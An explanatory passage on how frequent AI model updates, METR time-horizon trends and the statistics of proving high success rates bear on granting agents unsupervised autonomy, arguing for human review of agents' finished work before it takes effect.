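For high-volume work that is easy to correct, frequent updates hardly matter. An agent that sorts 10,000 customer emails a day completes 3,000 tasks in about seven hours. If staff normally redirect 1% of the emails and a new model doubles that rate, corrections rise from about 100 to 200 a day, and the company can see the problem by the next morning. It could install every version on release day and return to the previous one if corrections rise.

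In low-volume work with severe consequences, the main obstacle is the time it takes to collect enough results, and again not model updates. Suppose an agent proposes one change a day to the safety settings of a power network, and the operator wants a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. Collecting 30,000 clean results as evidence would take 82 years, so even a model that was never updated couldn't realistically earn autonomy. Approving one change a day takes little effort, so the operator has no good reason to give up human approval.

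Fast-changing models cause the most trouble on long tasks, and agents are taking on more of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

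The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried, while the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work is much harder than the benchmarks. Naam calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times the task length that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time in internal use, and 41 times the equivalent for Google.

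Completing half of all tasks is also far from enough for unsupervised work. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are costly or hard to detect. Showing 98% success takes about 150 tasks without a failure. An agent that finishes five long tasks a week needs 30 weeks to do that, longer than four of the seven versions in the table lasted. At one task a week, it needs almost three years, longer than any of the versions lasted. Even an agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has slightly less than an even chance of completing 150 tasks without a failure.

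Better models can make this worse. If a company always gives its agent the longest tasks it can manage, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks become ten times as long within a year. If the agent's working speed stays the same, it then produces a tenth as many results per month. Its record also consists mostly of shorter tasks than the ones it now does, so the operational profile has changed along with the model.

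Some results also take a long time to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Experts could judge those designs by reading them, but a company that lets an agent choose a research direction may not learn for a year whether the choice was good, and by then it may have replaced the model that made it.

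For work like this, it makes more sense to separate doing the task from putting the result into effect. The agent can work alone for days in a test environment, where its mistakes do no harm, and a person reviews the finished work before anyone uses it. If a task would have taken a person 27 hours and the review takes two, supervision uses about 7% of that time, so the company can review every task from every model version. The saving may shrink as tasks grow, because METR expects more capable agents to fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.
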